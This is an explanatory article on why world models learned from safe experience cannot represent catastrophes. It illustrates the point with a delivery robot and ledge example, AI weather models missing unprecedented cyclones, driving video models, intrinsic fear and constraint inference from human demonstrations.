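# Learning world models of catastrophes an agent must never experience

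## Why safe experience leaves catastrophes out of the model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given the current situation and an action. An agent, such as a robot or a piece of control software, can use one to predict the results of its actions before taking them. This is appealing for safety because a predicted accident hurts nobody. But the predictions are based on recorded experience and the designers' assumptions, and an agent that behaves safely while it learns records no accidents.

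### States, actions and imagined trajectories

Most work on this problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. For example, the agent might be a delivery robot that carries parcels between two wings of a building. The robot's *state* at each moment includes its position, speed and load, and the people and objects nearby. It takes an *action*, such as driving forward or turning, and the world moves to a new state. The new state is partly random because wheels slip and people walk about, so the *transition* from a state s under an action a is a probability distribution over next states s′. Each step also brings a *reward*, a number that the designers assign to what happened. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions.

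The robot normally takes a corridor. It could also drive along an open ledge above the loading bay, which would save time worth 1 unit of reward. If it slipped off, it would land among the people working below, for which the designers set a penalty of 1,000,000 units. The fall is a *catastrophe*, an outcome so harmful or irreversible that it must not happen even once, including during learning. Driving onto the ledge is a *hazard*, a state and action that can lead to a catastrophe.

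*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the safety literature on world models, describes their general form. The model condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. From that state and a candidate action, it predicts a probability distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, any safety cost, and events such as the end of the task. A planner feeds the model a sequence of actions and gets back an *imagined trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions generated by the model instead of the real environment. The planner does this for many candidate sequences, adds up the predicted rewards and costs of each, and carries out the best. Some systems instead use imagined trajectories to train a policy that no longer consults the model once deployed. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy can still retain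 the model's errors.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose the robot has driven the corridor for a year and has never touched the ledge. Its log is *safe data*, recorded experience that contains no catastrophe. Now compare two worlds. In W₁ the ledge is as secure as the corridor. In W₂ a wheel slips off it now and then. Everywhere else the two worlds are identical. Write U for the set of state-action pairs on which they differ (here, every way of driving on the ledge) and W(s′ | s, a) for the probability of the next state in world W. For a given starting point, the probability of the whole log D is a product over all its steps t:

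P(D | W) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · W(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history up to step t and π is the policy that chose the actions. The first factor depends only on the history, so it is the same in both worlds. The second could differ only if the pair (sₜ, aₜ) belonged to U, and no pair in the log does. The two products are equal, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(W₁ | D) / P(W₂ | D) = P(W₁) / P(W₂)

The data leave the odds unchanged. The derivation doesn't depend on the length of the log, so more years of corridor driving wouldn't change them either. The robot's uncertainty about the ledge is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and more data would reduce it, but those data would have to come from the ledge.

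The argument rests on two conditions. The first is that whoever chose the actions knew no more about the ledge than the log contains. Suppose a caretaker who once saw a trolley go over the edge had steered the robot all year. Her detours would be more likely in W₂ than in W₁, so the policy factor would no longer cancel and the log would carry evidence about the ledge. All of that evidence would come from her memory of the trolley, and none from the driving itself.

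The other condition is that the two worlds agree outside U. A robot may also give weight to worlds in which corridor and ledge vary together, perhaps because the same contractor laid both floors. A few skids in the corridor would then raise the predicted risk on the ledge. Learned models routinely generalise this way, often correctly, but the link between the two floors is still an assumption. The robot cannot test it from the log, because for every world in which the link holds, there is another that is identical outside U but in which the link fails.

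Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a severe version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every computable environment and then maximises expected reward. For any computable policy, they constructed an environment that matches the agent's ordinary expectations while the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then weighted this environment against the ordinary expectations in the ratio 1 to ε, for a small ε. Both predict the same observations with the same probabilities along the chosen policy, so following it never changes the ratio. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a departure is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), and the agent keeps to the policy as long as doing so is worth more than ε. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof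 by pairing every environment with a modified version of this kind, which no agent can distinguish from the original while it follows the policy.

AIXI gathers information when it expects the information to increase its reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a form of directed exploration that Bayesian agents with broad priors do automatically. The paper adds that this exploration is often too weak to overturn a belief that any deviation leads to disaster, because the agent never makes the deviation that would correct it. The delivery robot has the opposite prior, and it keeps its unfounded expectation of safety until it drives onto the ledge.

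### What the planner does with the gap

Let p be the probability of a fall that the world model assigns to one trip along the ledge. The planner values the shortcut at

1 − 1,000,000 × p

If p is exactly 0, the shortcut is worth 1 and the robot takes it. Raising the penalty to a billion changes nothing, because the penalty is multiplied by zero. If p is 0.00001, the expected loss is 10 against a gain of 1, and the robot declines. The break-even point is p = 0.000001, or one fall in a million trips. The choice therefore depends on differences in p of a few parts in a million, in a region where the model has no data.

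The robot's choice therefore depends on its prior. Suppose two robots have identical logs, but one starts with a fall probability of one in a thousand and the other with one in ten million. Their expected losses are 1,000 and 0.1. The first robot stays in the corridor permanently and never learns whether it was too cautious. The second drives onto the ledge on the first day, and if its estimate was too low, it learns this from a fall.

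A learned model's predictions can be arbitrary for state-action pairs missing from its data. In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) estimate transition probabilities from how often each next state followed a given state and action. This formula is undefined for a pair with no observations, so they assign equal probability to every state. They note that any default distribution would do, because their algorithm never uses it. The algorithm instead values the unseen pair as if it led to the worst state. This is one form of *conservative prior*, an assumption, made before any evidence, that the unknown may be dangerous.

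### Absent hazards and rare ones

A hazard can be missing from a log because it rarely strikes, or because the agent never went where it could strike. Suppose the designers had let the robot use the ledge, and that the probability of a fall in W₂ is one in 100,000 per trip. Each safe trip is then slightly more probable in W₁ than in W₂, and multiplies the odds of W₂ by 0.99999. After 300,000 safe trips, the odds have been multiplied by about 0.05. If the robot is in W₂, 100,000 trips have a 63 percent chance of including at least one fall. Ordinary driving on the ledge would therefore eventually show whether the rare hazard exists, but discovering a real one this way would require a fall that harms someone.

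Epidemiologists make this distinction precisely. To estimate a treatment's effect from hospital records, they need positivity, which means that every kind of patient must have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without it. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two ways this can fail. In a deterministic failure, some kind of patient could not have had one of the options, so the effect is not identifiable without further assumptions, however large the sample. In a stochastic failure, the option was open to such patients but none in the sample happened to take it, and the obvious remedy is to collect data on more patients. Doctors deliberately avoid giving penicillin to patients with a known allergy, much as the robot deliberately avoids the ledge, and this leaves a near-deterministic gap in the records.

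The worked example from Zivich and colleagues includes a group of 15 patients, all treated. It may be that nobody in this group could go untreated, or that one in a hundred does, in which case a sample of 15 would miss them 86 percent of the time. The data are the same in both cases, and Zivich and colleagues say that only background knowledge can tell them apart. A statistical model will still produce a number for the empty cell by extrapolating from neighbouring cells, but that number depends on the model's assumptions. Flexible machine learning has the same problem, and its estimates can depend on a technical setting in place of data on the missing patients. When Zivich and colleagues considered estimating the treatment probabilities with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, requiring at least ten patients in each final branch gave values close to those of a simple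 regression. With a minimum of five, the forest could return a probability of zero.

In reinforcement learning the corresponding term is *coverage*, the set of states and actions that appear in the training data in useful numbers. Even a large dataset may hold many views of a scene and hardly any outcomes of a particular action in it, as Wang and colleagues observe. The robot's camera may film the ledge every day through a corridor window, and the log would still hold no example of driving on it. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed logs, describes it as a natural assumption that the data cover every state-action pair reachable under any policy. That assumption is reasonable in Go, where losing a game does no harm. For the delivery robot, the reachable pairs include those that end in the loading bay, so a log that covered them all would have to include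 falls.

### Why trial and error cannot fill the gap

The standard remedy for missing data is to collect it. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives a small example with three options. The old log contains only the third option, which was best when the log was recorded, but the first is best in the learner's current environment. More old data wouldn't help, so the learner has to explore, and its losses grow with the square root of the number of rounds it plays, however large the log is. Those losses are tolerable when choosing among advertisements, for example, because a bad trial does bounded harm and another trial follows, but neither is true of a catastrophe.

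Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) put this problem on the research agenda as "safe exploration" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though they acknowledged a sizable earlier literature. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They pointed out that common exploration rules make no attempt to avoid such dangers. Epsilon-greedy occasionally picks a random action, and R-max treats anything unexplored as promising, which is the worst available assumption on the ledge. More sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could be even more dangerous, since a coherent bad plan can do more damage than a random action.

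Engineers often work around this by programming the avoidance directly. For instance, a robot helicopter can switch to a fixed routine that gains height when it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but they doubt that it extends to an agent that runs a power grid. They give the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. The person needs only a tiny bit of prior knowledge to choose the book. The example is useful partly because it assumes that somebody has already encountered tigers and written the book.

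Two years later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that "the agent needs to learn about unsafe states without visiting them." They noted that most research on deep reinforcement learning took place in simulation, where the worst case is that the experimenter restarts the program. In real tasks, a personal assistant might send an email it should never send, or a cooking robot might reach for a poisonous ingredient.

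Even a log that covers good behaviour thoroughly doesn't show how to recover once something has gone wrong. A long log of corridor driving, for example, includes no practice in steering with one wheel over the edge. Zurek and colleagues prove that this is a problem for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Their simplest case has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with a reward of 0. Each state has one action that stays put and another that occasionally leads to the other state. However much data the learner has from the good state, if it has too few samples from the bad one, there remains a fixed chance that it never sees the way out, cannot tell the two actions there apart, and gets stuck. The result concerns the very long run. Over a short horizon starting from the good state, a rare slip into the bad state reduces the average reward only slightly, but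 that is little reassurance when the slip itself is the catastrophe.

What an agent can still guarantee when some mistakes are irreversible has become a subject for theorems of its own.

### Knowing what would happen and knowing that it is unacceptable

The robot could go over the edge because of an error of *dynamics*, about what would happen, or an error of *evaluation*, about whether what happens is acceptable. In the first case, the designers included the penalty of 1,000,000, but the model wrongly predicts that the wheels will hold. In the second, the model correctly predicts the fall, but the reward function counts only parcels, so it includes no penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between a hazard that the model underestimates and one that the objective omits, and they warn against blaming an inaccurate model for a missing objective or the reverse.

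Safe experience teaches an agent too little about both what its actions would cause and how bad the results would be. Leike and colleagues propose to learn the evaluation separately, with a *reward model*, which is trained on human judgements to score how good or unsafe a state or action is. They want it to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent away from bad ones. But those states may be *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the model's training data, and they concede that machine learning models typically give no meaningful predictions there. They saw no principled solution. Which kind of knowledge the agent lacks more also varies from case to case. An email assistant can easily predict that a message will arrive, but it doesn't know that this message must not be sent. In the ledge example, everybody agrees that a fall would be bad, but the agent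 doesn't know how often its wheels slip.

Amodei and colleagues listed several research directions: expert demonstrations, exploration in simulators, exploration within bounds known to be safe, supervision by a trusted policy or by people, and decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Unlike the others, the last adds no knowledge of the hazard. A planner that considers only the worst outcome possible under its model will still overlook a fall to which the model assigns probability zero.

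The two-worlds argument shows that an agent cannot learn about the hazard from its own safe experience, so any such method must get that knowledge from another source. That source may provide only half of what the planner needs. A caretaker who stops the robot at the start of the ledge teaches it that driving there is unacceptable, but teaches it nothing about friction. A physics simulator can show the robot falling ten thousand times, but somebody still has to specify that there are people in the loading bay.

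## What learned models predict about hazards they have never seen

The delivery robot's world model has to assign some probability to a fall from the ledge, even though its log contains no trips there. If the model is a table of counts, the designers can see the missing entry and decide what to put in it. A neural network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers that turns any input into an output, so it produces a prediction for the ledge as readily as for the corridor, with no visible gap where the data is missing.

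### What a network outputs far from its data

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions moved towards a single constant. This constant was close to the best guess the network could have made from its training data without looking at the input. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, it is roughly the frequency of each digit in the training data. The networks, which handled images or text, were trained on eight datasets and tested on inputs such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. Many researchers had assumed that outputs on such inputs would be erratic.

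Each layer of a network multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The weights fit patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the constants come to dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that the constants together come close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they do not claim to know exactly when networks behave this way.

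Whether the blind guess is safe depends on the training data. In one experiment, networks predicted the reward for each choice, which was +1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, a blind choice earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on its constant guess will abstain. This default is cautious because the training data included penalties for mistakes. The robot's log, by contrast, records no falls, so if a network learns from it to predict whether a trip ends in a fall, the best constant is a probability of zero. Training pushes the output towards zero, but the output never quite reaches it. Whether it stops above or below the break-even point of one in a million depends on incidental choices, such as how long the designers ran the training.

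### Removing the strongest storms from a weather model

Testing what a model predicts about an unfamiliar kind of catastrophe requires a real example and a model trained without any like it. Weather records make this possible. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each prediction as input to forecast further. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

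Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on five versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015. The first was the full dataset. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the second version left out every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes. The third version, a control, left out the same number of samples, chosen at random from those without such storms. The other two each left out the strong storms of a single ocean basin. The researchers trained five networks on each version, all from different random starting points, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined as those with pressures below 970 hPa. With 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, the five networks trained on each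 version produced 5,100 forecasts in total.

Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late, and the control version did equally well. Every forecast from the version without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then strengthen slowly, with its pressure never below 980 hPa in the five days. A forecaster relying on that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output would have suggested that it was wrong.

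Across all 20 storms, the forecasts went wrong near the edge of the training data. When they started from a weak storm, the model trained without strong storms had some skill for about a day. Then, as the real pressure approached 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become numerically unstable. Later, in *SIAM News*, Sun and colleagues described the model as reverting to the distribution it had learned. This resembles the drift towards a familiar constant in image and text networks, although nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

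The training data still included storms outside the tropics, which often reach very low pressures, but these didn't help the model with the missing tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to different physics. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and their low pressure comes with violent wind. Outside the tropics, the link between pressure and wind is much weaker, and very low pressure can come with light winds.

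Training on strong tropical cyclones from one ocean helped the model predict them in another. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted strengthening for all 13 storms tested there, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the version trained on everything. The version trained without strong Atlantic storms also predicted strengthening for every Atlantic test storm. Both usually did worse than the full version, perhaps because they had fewer intense storms to learn from. Sun and colleagues call this transfer surprising because the network's inputs implicitly reveal location, so it could have tied strong storms to particular places.

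Even the full version had not learned all the relevant physics. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient and the forces from the wind's rotation nearly balance. In the forecasts, this balance broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and the full version preserved it no better than the version trained without strong storms. The full version's advantage on Category 5 storms therefore seems to have come from training on similar ones.

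### Newer weather models and broken records

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that gives a single forecast, but they expected their result to apply to newer models too. A later study seemed to support them, finding that three other single-forecast models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) underestimated how often and by how much the weather broke local records. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues dispute that interpretation in *Beyond the record* (2026). A model trained to minimise squared error predicts an average of the plausible futures. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 39 or 43 degrees, its best forecast is 41, so even a perfect forecast of the average will look too low to anyone who checks only the days that reached 43.

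Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four AI systems that produce a range of forecasts, comparing them with the leading physics-based ensemble on weather records set in 2022. The AI systems did better on record heat and cold at almost every margin and forecast length, but their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39 to 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the two AI systems they tested.

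These results are good evidence against the idea that AI models generally fail beyond local records, but weaker evidence about hazards with no precedent. Neither study removed anything from the training data, and the records were for one place and one part of the year, so the data may well have included similar heat at other places or times of year. The averaging argument also doesn't explain the cyclone result, because all of Sun and colleagues' versions used the same architecture and training procedure, and the full version still predicted Category 5 storms.

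Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that a newer system, FGN, located cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025, but still tended to underestimate peak winds. Sun and colleagues found a similar split between location and intensity. Their model trained without strong storms predicted cyclone paths about as well as the one trained on the full data. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are common in any training set.

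One recent experiment suggests, however, that a model can generate events worse than any in its training data when it is given a setting for extreme events. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms. Its developers withheld the most severe storms from training, then generated 32 possible versions of each from its first hours of rain. They also gave the model a setting for extreme storms, which they had derived from the training data. Many of the generated storms were longer and more intense than any in the training data, and they extended towards the worst of the withheld storms. The designers of a robot that plans routes would supply a similar setting only if they already suspected a hazard, such as a ledge.

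### Video and driving models

World models for robots and cars increasingly generate video. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models learn physical laws, using simple simulations of moving and colliding objects in which classical mechanics determines every frame. The models predicted almost perfectly within the range of their training data, and larger models trained on more data became better at new combinations of familiar elements. They failed outside the training range, even when scaled up. They appeared to copy the nearest training example instead of applying a rule, and they matched examples by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. A model like this could mistake a ledge for a corridor of the same colour.

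This problem is acute in driving because nearly all recorded driving is safe. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on the usual data, in which careful drivers rarely crash or leave the road, consistently produce futures that are safe but wrong. In the paper's example, an earlier model called Vista generates a video in which the car does not follow a command to steer off the road. This error is especially harmful in planning, because a planner cannot use the model to identify dangerous commands if every steering command produces a video of competent driving.

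The numerical evidence mainly covers safe driving. On recordings from the company Waymo, Yang and colleagues gave each model the path that the human driver took and measured how far the generated video departed from it. Vista scored 1.89, where lower is better and the real footage scored 0.58. For hazardous commands, they had people compare the generated videos for realism and for how well they followed the command. Measuring these videos the same way as the Waymo ones would require footage of drivers carrying out hazardous commands, which the recordings don't contain. Yang and colleagues' remedy is to add reckless driving from a simulator, which is discussed later with other uses of simulators.

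Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied this kind of failure across many tasks. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them, and distinguished three ways it goes wrong:

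- The model misperceives the current scene. Shown an unfamiliar maze, it may place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The model ignores the action, and predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. Vista's failure to leave the road looks like a case of this.
- The imagined trajectory drifts into impossible events, such as a ball in the game of Pong jumping back into play after a point.

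Hansen and Wang trace all three to poor coverage. They devised three warning signals that need no extra training. One measures how much the results disagree when the same prediction is repeated several times with different random noise. On about 9,000 clips held out of training, each signal correlated with the error of the imagined trajectory at roughly 0.8 in absolute value. But these clips came from the training tasks, so the figure is better evidence about gaps in coverage of familiar tasks than about wholly new hazards.

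Hansen and Wang then tried to close the gaps. The 20 tasks with the most footage supplied 26 percent of all frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7 percent. Sampling every task equally during further training improved the imagined videos by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy and made the model more responsive to actions. Resampling cannot add situations missing from the recordings, so they also collected data for ten new tasks, using a warning signal as a curiosity reward. The agent imagined many trajectories and carried out the one on which the model seemed most likely to be wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, random behaviour scored 0.118 on the new tasks and planning with the original model scored 0.276. Fifty trajectories per task collected this way raised the planning score to 0.325, close to the 0.362 achieved with data from experts or human players.

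This works well in a simulator, but the same curiosity reward would send the delivery robot onto the ledge. Hansen and Wang also caution that their results, which come from a fairly small model and simulated tasks, may not carry over to real robots.

### How a planner finds the favourable errors

A world model's average error understates the danger because a planner picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes. Wang and colleagues observe that this favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In their example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from its sensors. Its internal state no longer includes the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it.

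To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the delivery robot compares 1,000 equally good routes, and the model's errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 units of reward for the 990 corridor routes and 1 unit for the 10 ledge routes, where the model has no data. The best-looking corridor route will then seem about 0.3 units better than it is, and the best-looking ledge route about 1.5 units better. The robot will almost always choose a ledge route, even though only one percent of the routes are on the ledge. If it searched more thoroughly and compared 100 ledge routes, the best-looking one would seem 2.5 units better than it is.

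The calculation assumes that errors are as often too pessimistic as too optimistic. The cyclone and driving results suggest that when models get unseen hazards wrong, they tend to predict something like the outcomes in their training data, which are harmless if the data are safe. A planner can also exploit stranger errors. A later section describes a model whose errors let an imagined car jump out of a failure region.

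### When extrapolation works

Extrapolation sometimes succeeds, most clearly when familiar and unfamiliar hazards share the same physics. For example, storms in one ocean helped the model predict storms in another. In their *SIAM News* account, Sun and colleagues report that AI models could likewise forecast extreme rainfall that was unprecedented in one region but common in others. Models can also do well on new combinations of familiar parts, as the simulated collisions showed. A robot that has skidded on wet floors and driven along dry ledges might therefore predict a skid on a wet ledge quite well.

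It is hard to know beforehand which case applies. Sun and colleagues found that versions of FourCastNet trained with and without strong storms performed about equally well on global weather, on tropical weather as a whole and on storms of Categories 1 and 2. They differed only on Category 5 storms, so tests on calm years alone would not have revealed the difference. For a robot learning safely, the equivalent of the Category 5 test data would be recordings of falls.

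Designers can run a weaker test by withholding the most severe events in their data and checking whether the model predicts them. A model that fails deserves little trust, but passing shows only that the model can extrapolate as far as the withheld events. The version trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day of forecasts that started from weak storms, so a test that ended there would have missed the failure. To rely on the model beyond their most severe recorded event, designers have to assume that the same physics still applies. They cannot confirm this from the log, as with the link between the robot's two floors.

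### Forgetting a catastrophe after learning to avoid it

An agent can forget what it learned from an accident. As it improves, it stops visiting the dangerous states, and they disappear from its recent data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) describes a cycle in which the agent has an accident, learns to avoid it, forgets why, returns to the dangerous states and has the accident again. The paper compares this to a self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to remember to avoid them.

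Lipton and colleagues worked with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the total future reward that follows each action. The agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Accidents eventually drop out of the buffer if it holds only recent experience, and become an ever smaller share of the samples if it keeps everything. In both cases the network's estimates for dangerous states can change as it trains on other states, because the same weights produce all the estimates. An agent that stored a separate number for each state would not have this problem. A larger penalty for accidents does not solve it, since the penalty affects learning only when an accident appears in a training sample. The researchers showed the cycle of forgetting and repeating accidents in a toy problem with two actions and in Cart-Pole, a standard task in which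 the agent balances a pole on a cart. The next section describes another experiment, which measured forgetting in Pong.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, stores the evidence of danger separately. The designers first specify which states count as catastrophes and choose a *fear radius*, a number of steps k. The agent then learns as usual, with three additions:

1. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm copies the k states that led up to it into a *danger buffer*. Earlier states from that attempt go into a safe buffer. The algorithm never deletes the danger states, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.
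2. A second network, the *fear model* F, learns to tell the two kinds of state apart. Half of its training examples come from each buffer, so danger always makes up half of what it sees, however long ago the last accident was.
3. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value that the main network learns to predict.

Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the new learning target for an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′ is

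y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

The middle term is the network's estimate of the best that can follow from s′ over the next actions a′. The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 10 and the fear model gives 0.8 for the start of the ledge, the target falls by 8 units, far more than the 1 unit of time saved. The 0.8 works as an alarm, but a planner that needed the actual probability of a fall would have to correct it, because the even mixture of examples makes danger look far more common than it is.

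The penalty could make the agent too cautious, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward this can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, then an agent with a perfect fear model loses at most λε of average reward, where λ is the penalty's weight. With λ at 10 and ε at one in 1,000, the loss is at most 0.01. The guarantee depends on the designers being right that good behaviour rarely passes close to catastrophe, so it would mean little for a job like window cleaning, which is done near a dangerous drop.

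In the toy problems, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. Lipton and colleagues also tested Atari games, where they counted each lost life as a catastrophe. The method raised scores in Seaquest and Asteroids, and it also reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids. The improvement was largest in Freeway. When the fear radius was too small, the fear model responded only once a catastrophe was inevitable, and the penalty did not seem to help.

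However, the danger buffer starts out empty, and only catastrophes fill it. Designers can specify that a fall counts as a catastrophe, but the fear model learns which states lead to one from the falls themselves, so intrinsic fear can prevent a second fall but not the first. The accidents don't have to be the agent's own, though, and a person who already knows where the ledge is could label the dangerous states before the robot reaches them.

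## Learning hazards from human demonstrations and interventions

People often know about a danger because they have seen or heard about an accident, and they can pass this knowledge on without repeating the accident. They can do the task themselves while the agent records what they avoid, or they can watch the agent and stop it before it does something dangerous. The records can then include evidence that the robot could not get from its own driving, as with the caretaker who had seen a trolley go over the edge.

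### Inferring hazards from what experts avoid

Suppose the caretaker steers the delivery robot for ten trips. She takes the corridor every time, although the ledge would be quicker. The robot could reason that a person in a hurry would have used the ledge unless something ruled it out. *Constraint inference* turns this reasoning into a calculation. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the designers already have a model of the environment and know the expert's goal, such as reaching the other wing quickly. The method then infers the *constraint*, a set of state-action pairs that the expert treats as forbidden.

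Real experts are not perfectly consistent, so in this model a better route is more probable but not certain. If the constraint C allows a trajectory ξ, its probability is

P(ξ | C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C)

and if C forbids it, its probability is 0. R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory, and β measures how reliably the expert picks the best one. Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR(ξ)) over all the allowed trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding something that the expert never did makes Z(C) smaller, so every demonstration becomes more probable. For N independent demonstrations D, the improvement is

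P(D | C) / P(D | no constraint) = 1 / (1 − q)^N

where q is the probability that an expert without the constraint would have done something that C forbids.

If the ledge saves 1 unit and β is 1.4, an unconstrained expert would take it with probability 0.8 on each trip. The probability of avoiding it on all ten trips would then be 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.0000001. If the ledge is forbidden, the corridor is the only route left, so that probability is 1. The ten trips are therefore about ten million times more likely if the ledge is forbidden than if it is allowed.

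Now suppose the ledge is useful on only one trip in a hundred. A caretaker who considers it perfectly safe would still avoid it on ten trips in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Ten such trips therefore favour the constraint by only 1.1 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 300.

Scobee and Sastry found this weakness in their own test. Simulated experts crossed a grid of 81 squares from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, under several constraints, including a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left. After 100 demonstrations, the algorithm had not found this ban, because experts heading right would hardly ever make such a move even without it. The same problem affects the office-cleaning robot from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Human cleaners never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but they would have no reason to do so even if outlets were harmless. Demonstrations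 of mopping therefore give almost no evidence about whether outlets are dangerous. A robot that tries actions at random could well reach one.

The robot can also infer a hazard that doesn't exist. The caretaker may avoid the ledge because it is draughty, or because she doesn't know it is there, and her ten trips would look the same. This mistake usually wastes only some time, but a method that makes it everywhere is useless. The formula favours it because forbidding any unobserved action raises the likelihood a little, so the best-fitting constraint C forbids everything the experts didn't do. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's goals from behaviour, has a similar difficulty, because many different goals can explain the same actions. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) accordingly describes constraint learning as ill-posed.

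Designers can limit the choice to a library of plausible constraints, or penalise large ones. Scobee and Sastry instead add simple constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that explains the most, and stop when the next would improve the fit too little. They tested this on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned how people normally walked through the empty space, then looked for what changed when the obstacle was there. The algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three empty ones. A lower stopping threshold might have filled in more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false squares. The method also requires that no demonstration breaks the constraint. If the caretaker used the ledge even once, the formula would assign zero likelihood to a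 constraint against using it.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers unsafe regions from the routes an expert did not take. If the expert chose the best safe route by the task's objective, any better route must be unsafe somewhere. The method samples many of these better routes and searches for an unsafe region that would explain why the expert took none of them. Under its assumptions, it can guarantee that some places are unsafe. But it cannot detect a hazard that lies on none of the better routes, because the expert's choice gives no evidence about it.

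Both methods treat the environment as largely predictable, but a fall from the ledge happens by chance. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the likelihood to random outcomes and estimated both the constraint and how much risk the expert tolerates. If the caretaker accepts a small chance of a fall when she is late, her choices reflect both the danger and her tolerance for risk, and a robot that copied them would adopt that tolerance.

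### Certifying only what people have shown

The caretaker's ten trips were informative because the robot knew she wanted to save time. A robot learning from recordings of many drivers rarely knows what each one wanted, since their destinations and driving styles differ. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that every driver obeyed the same constraints.

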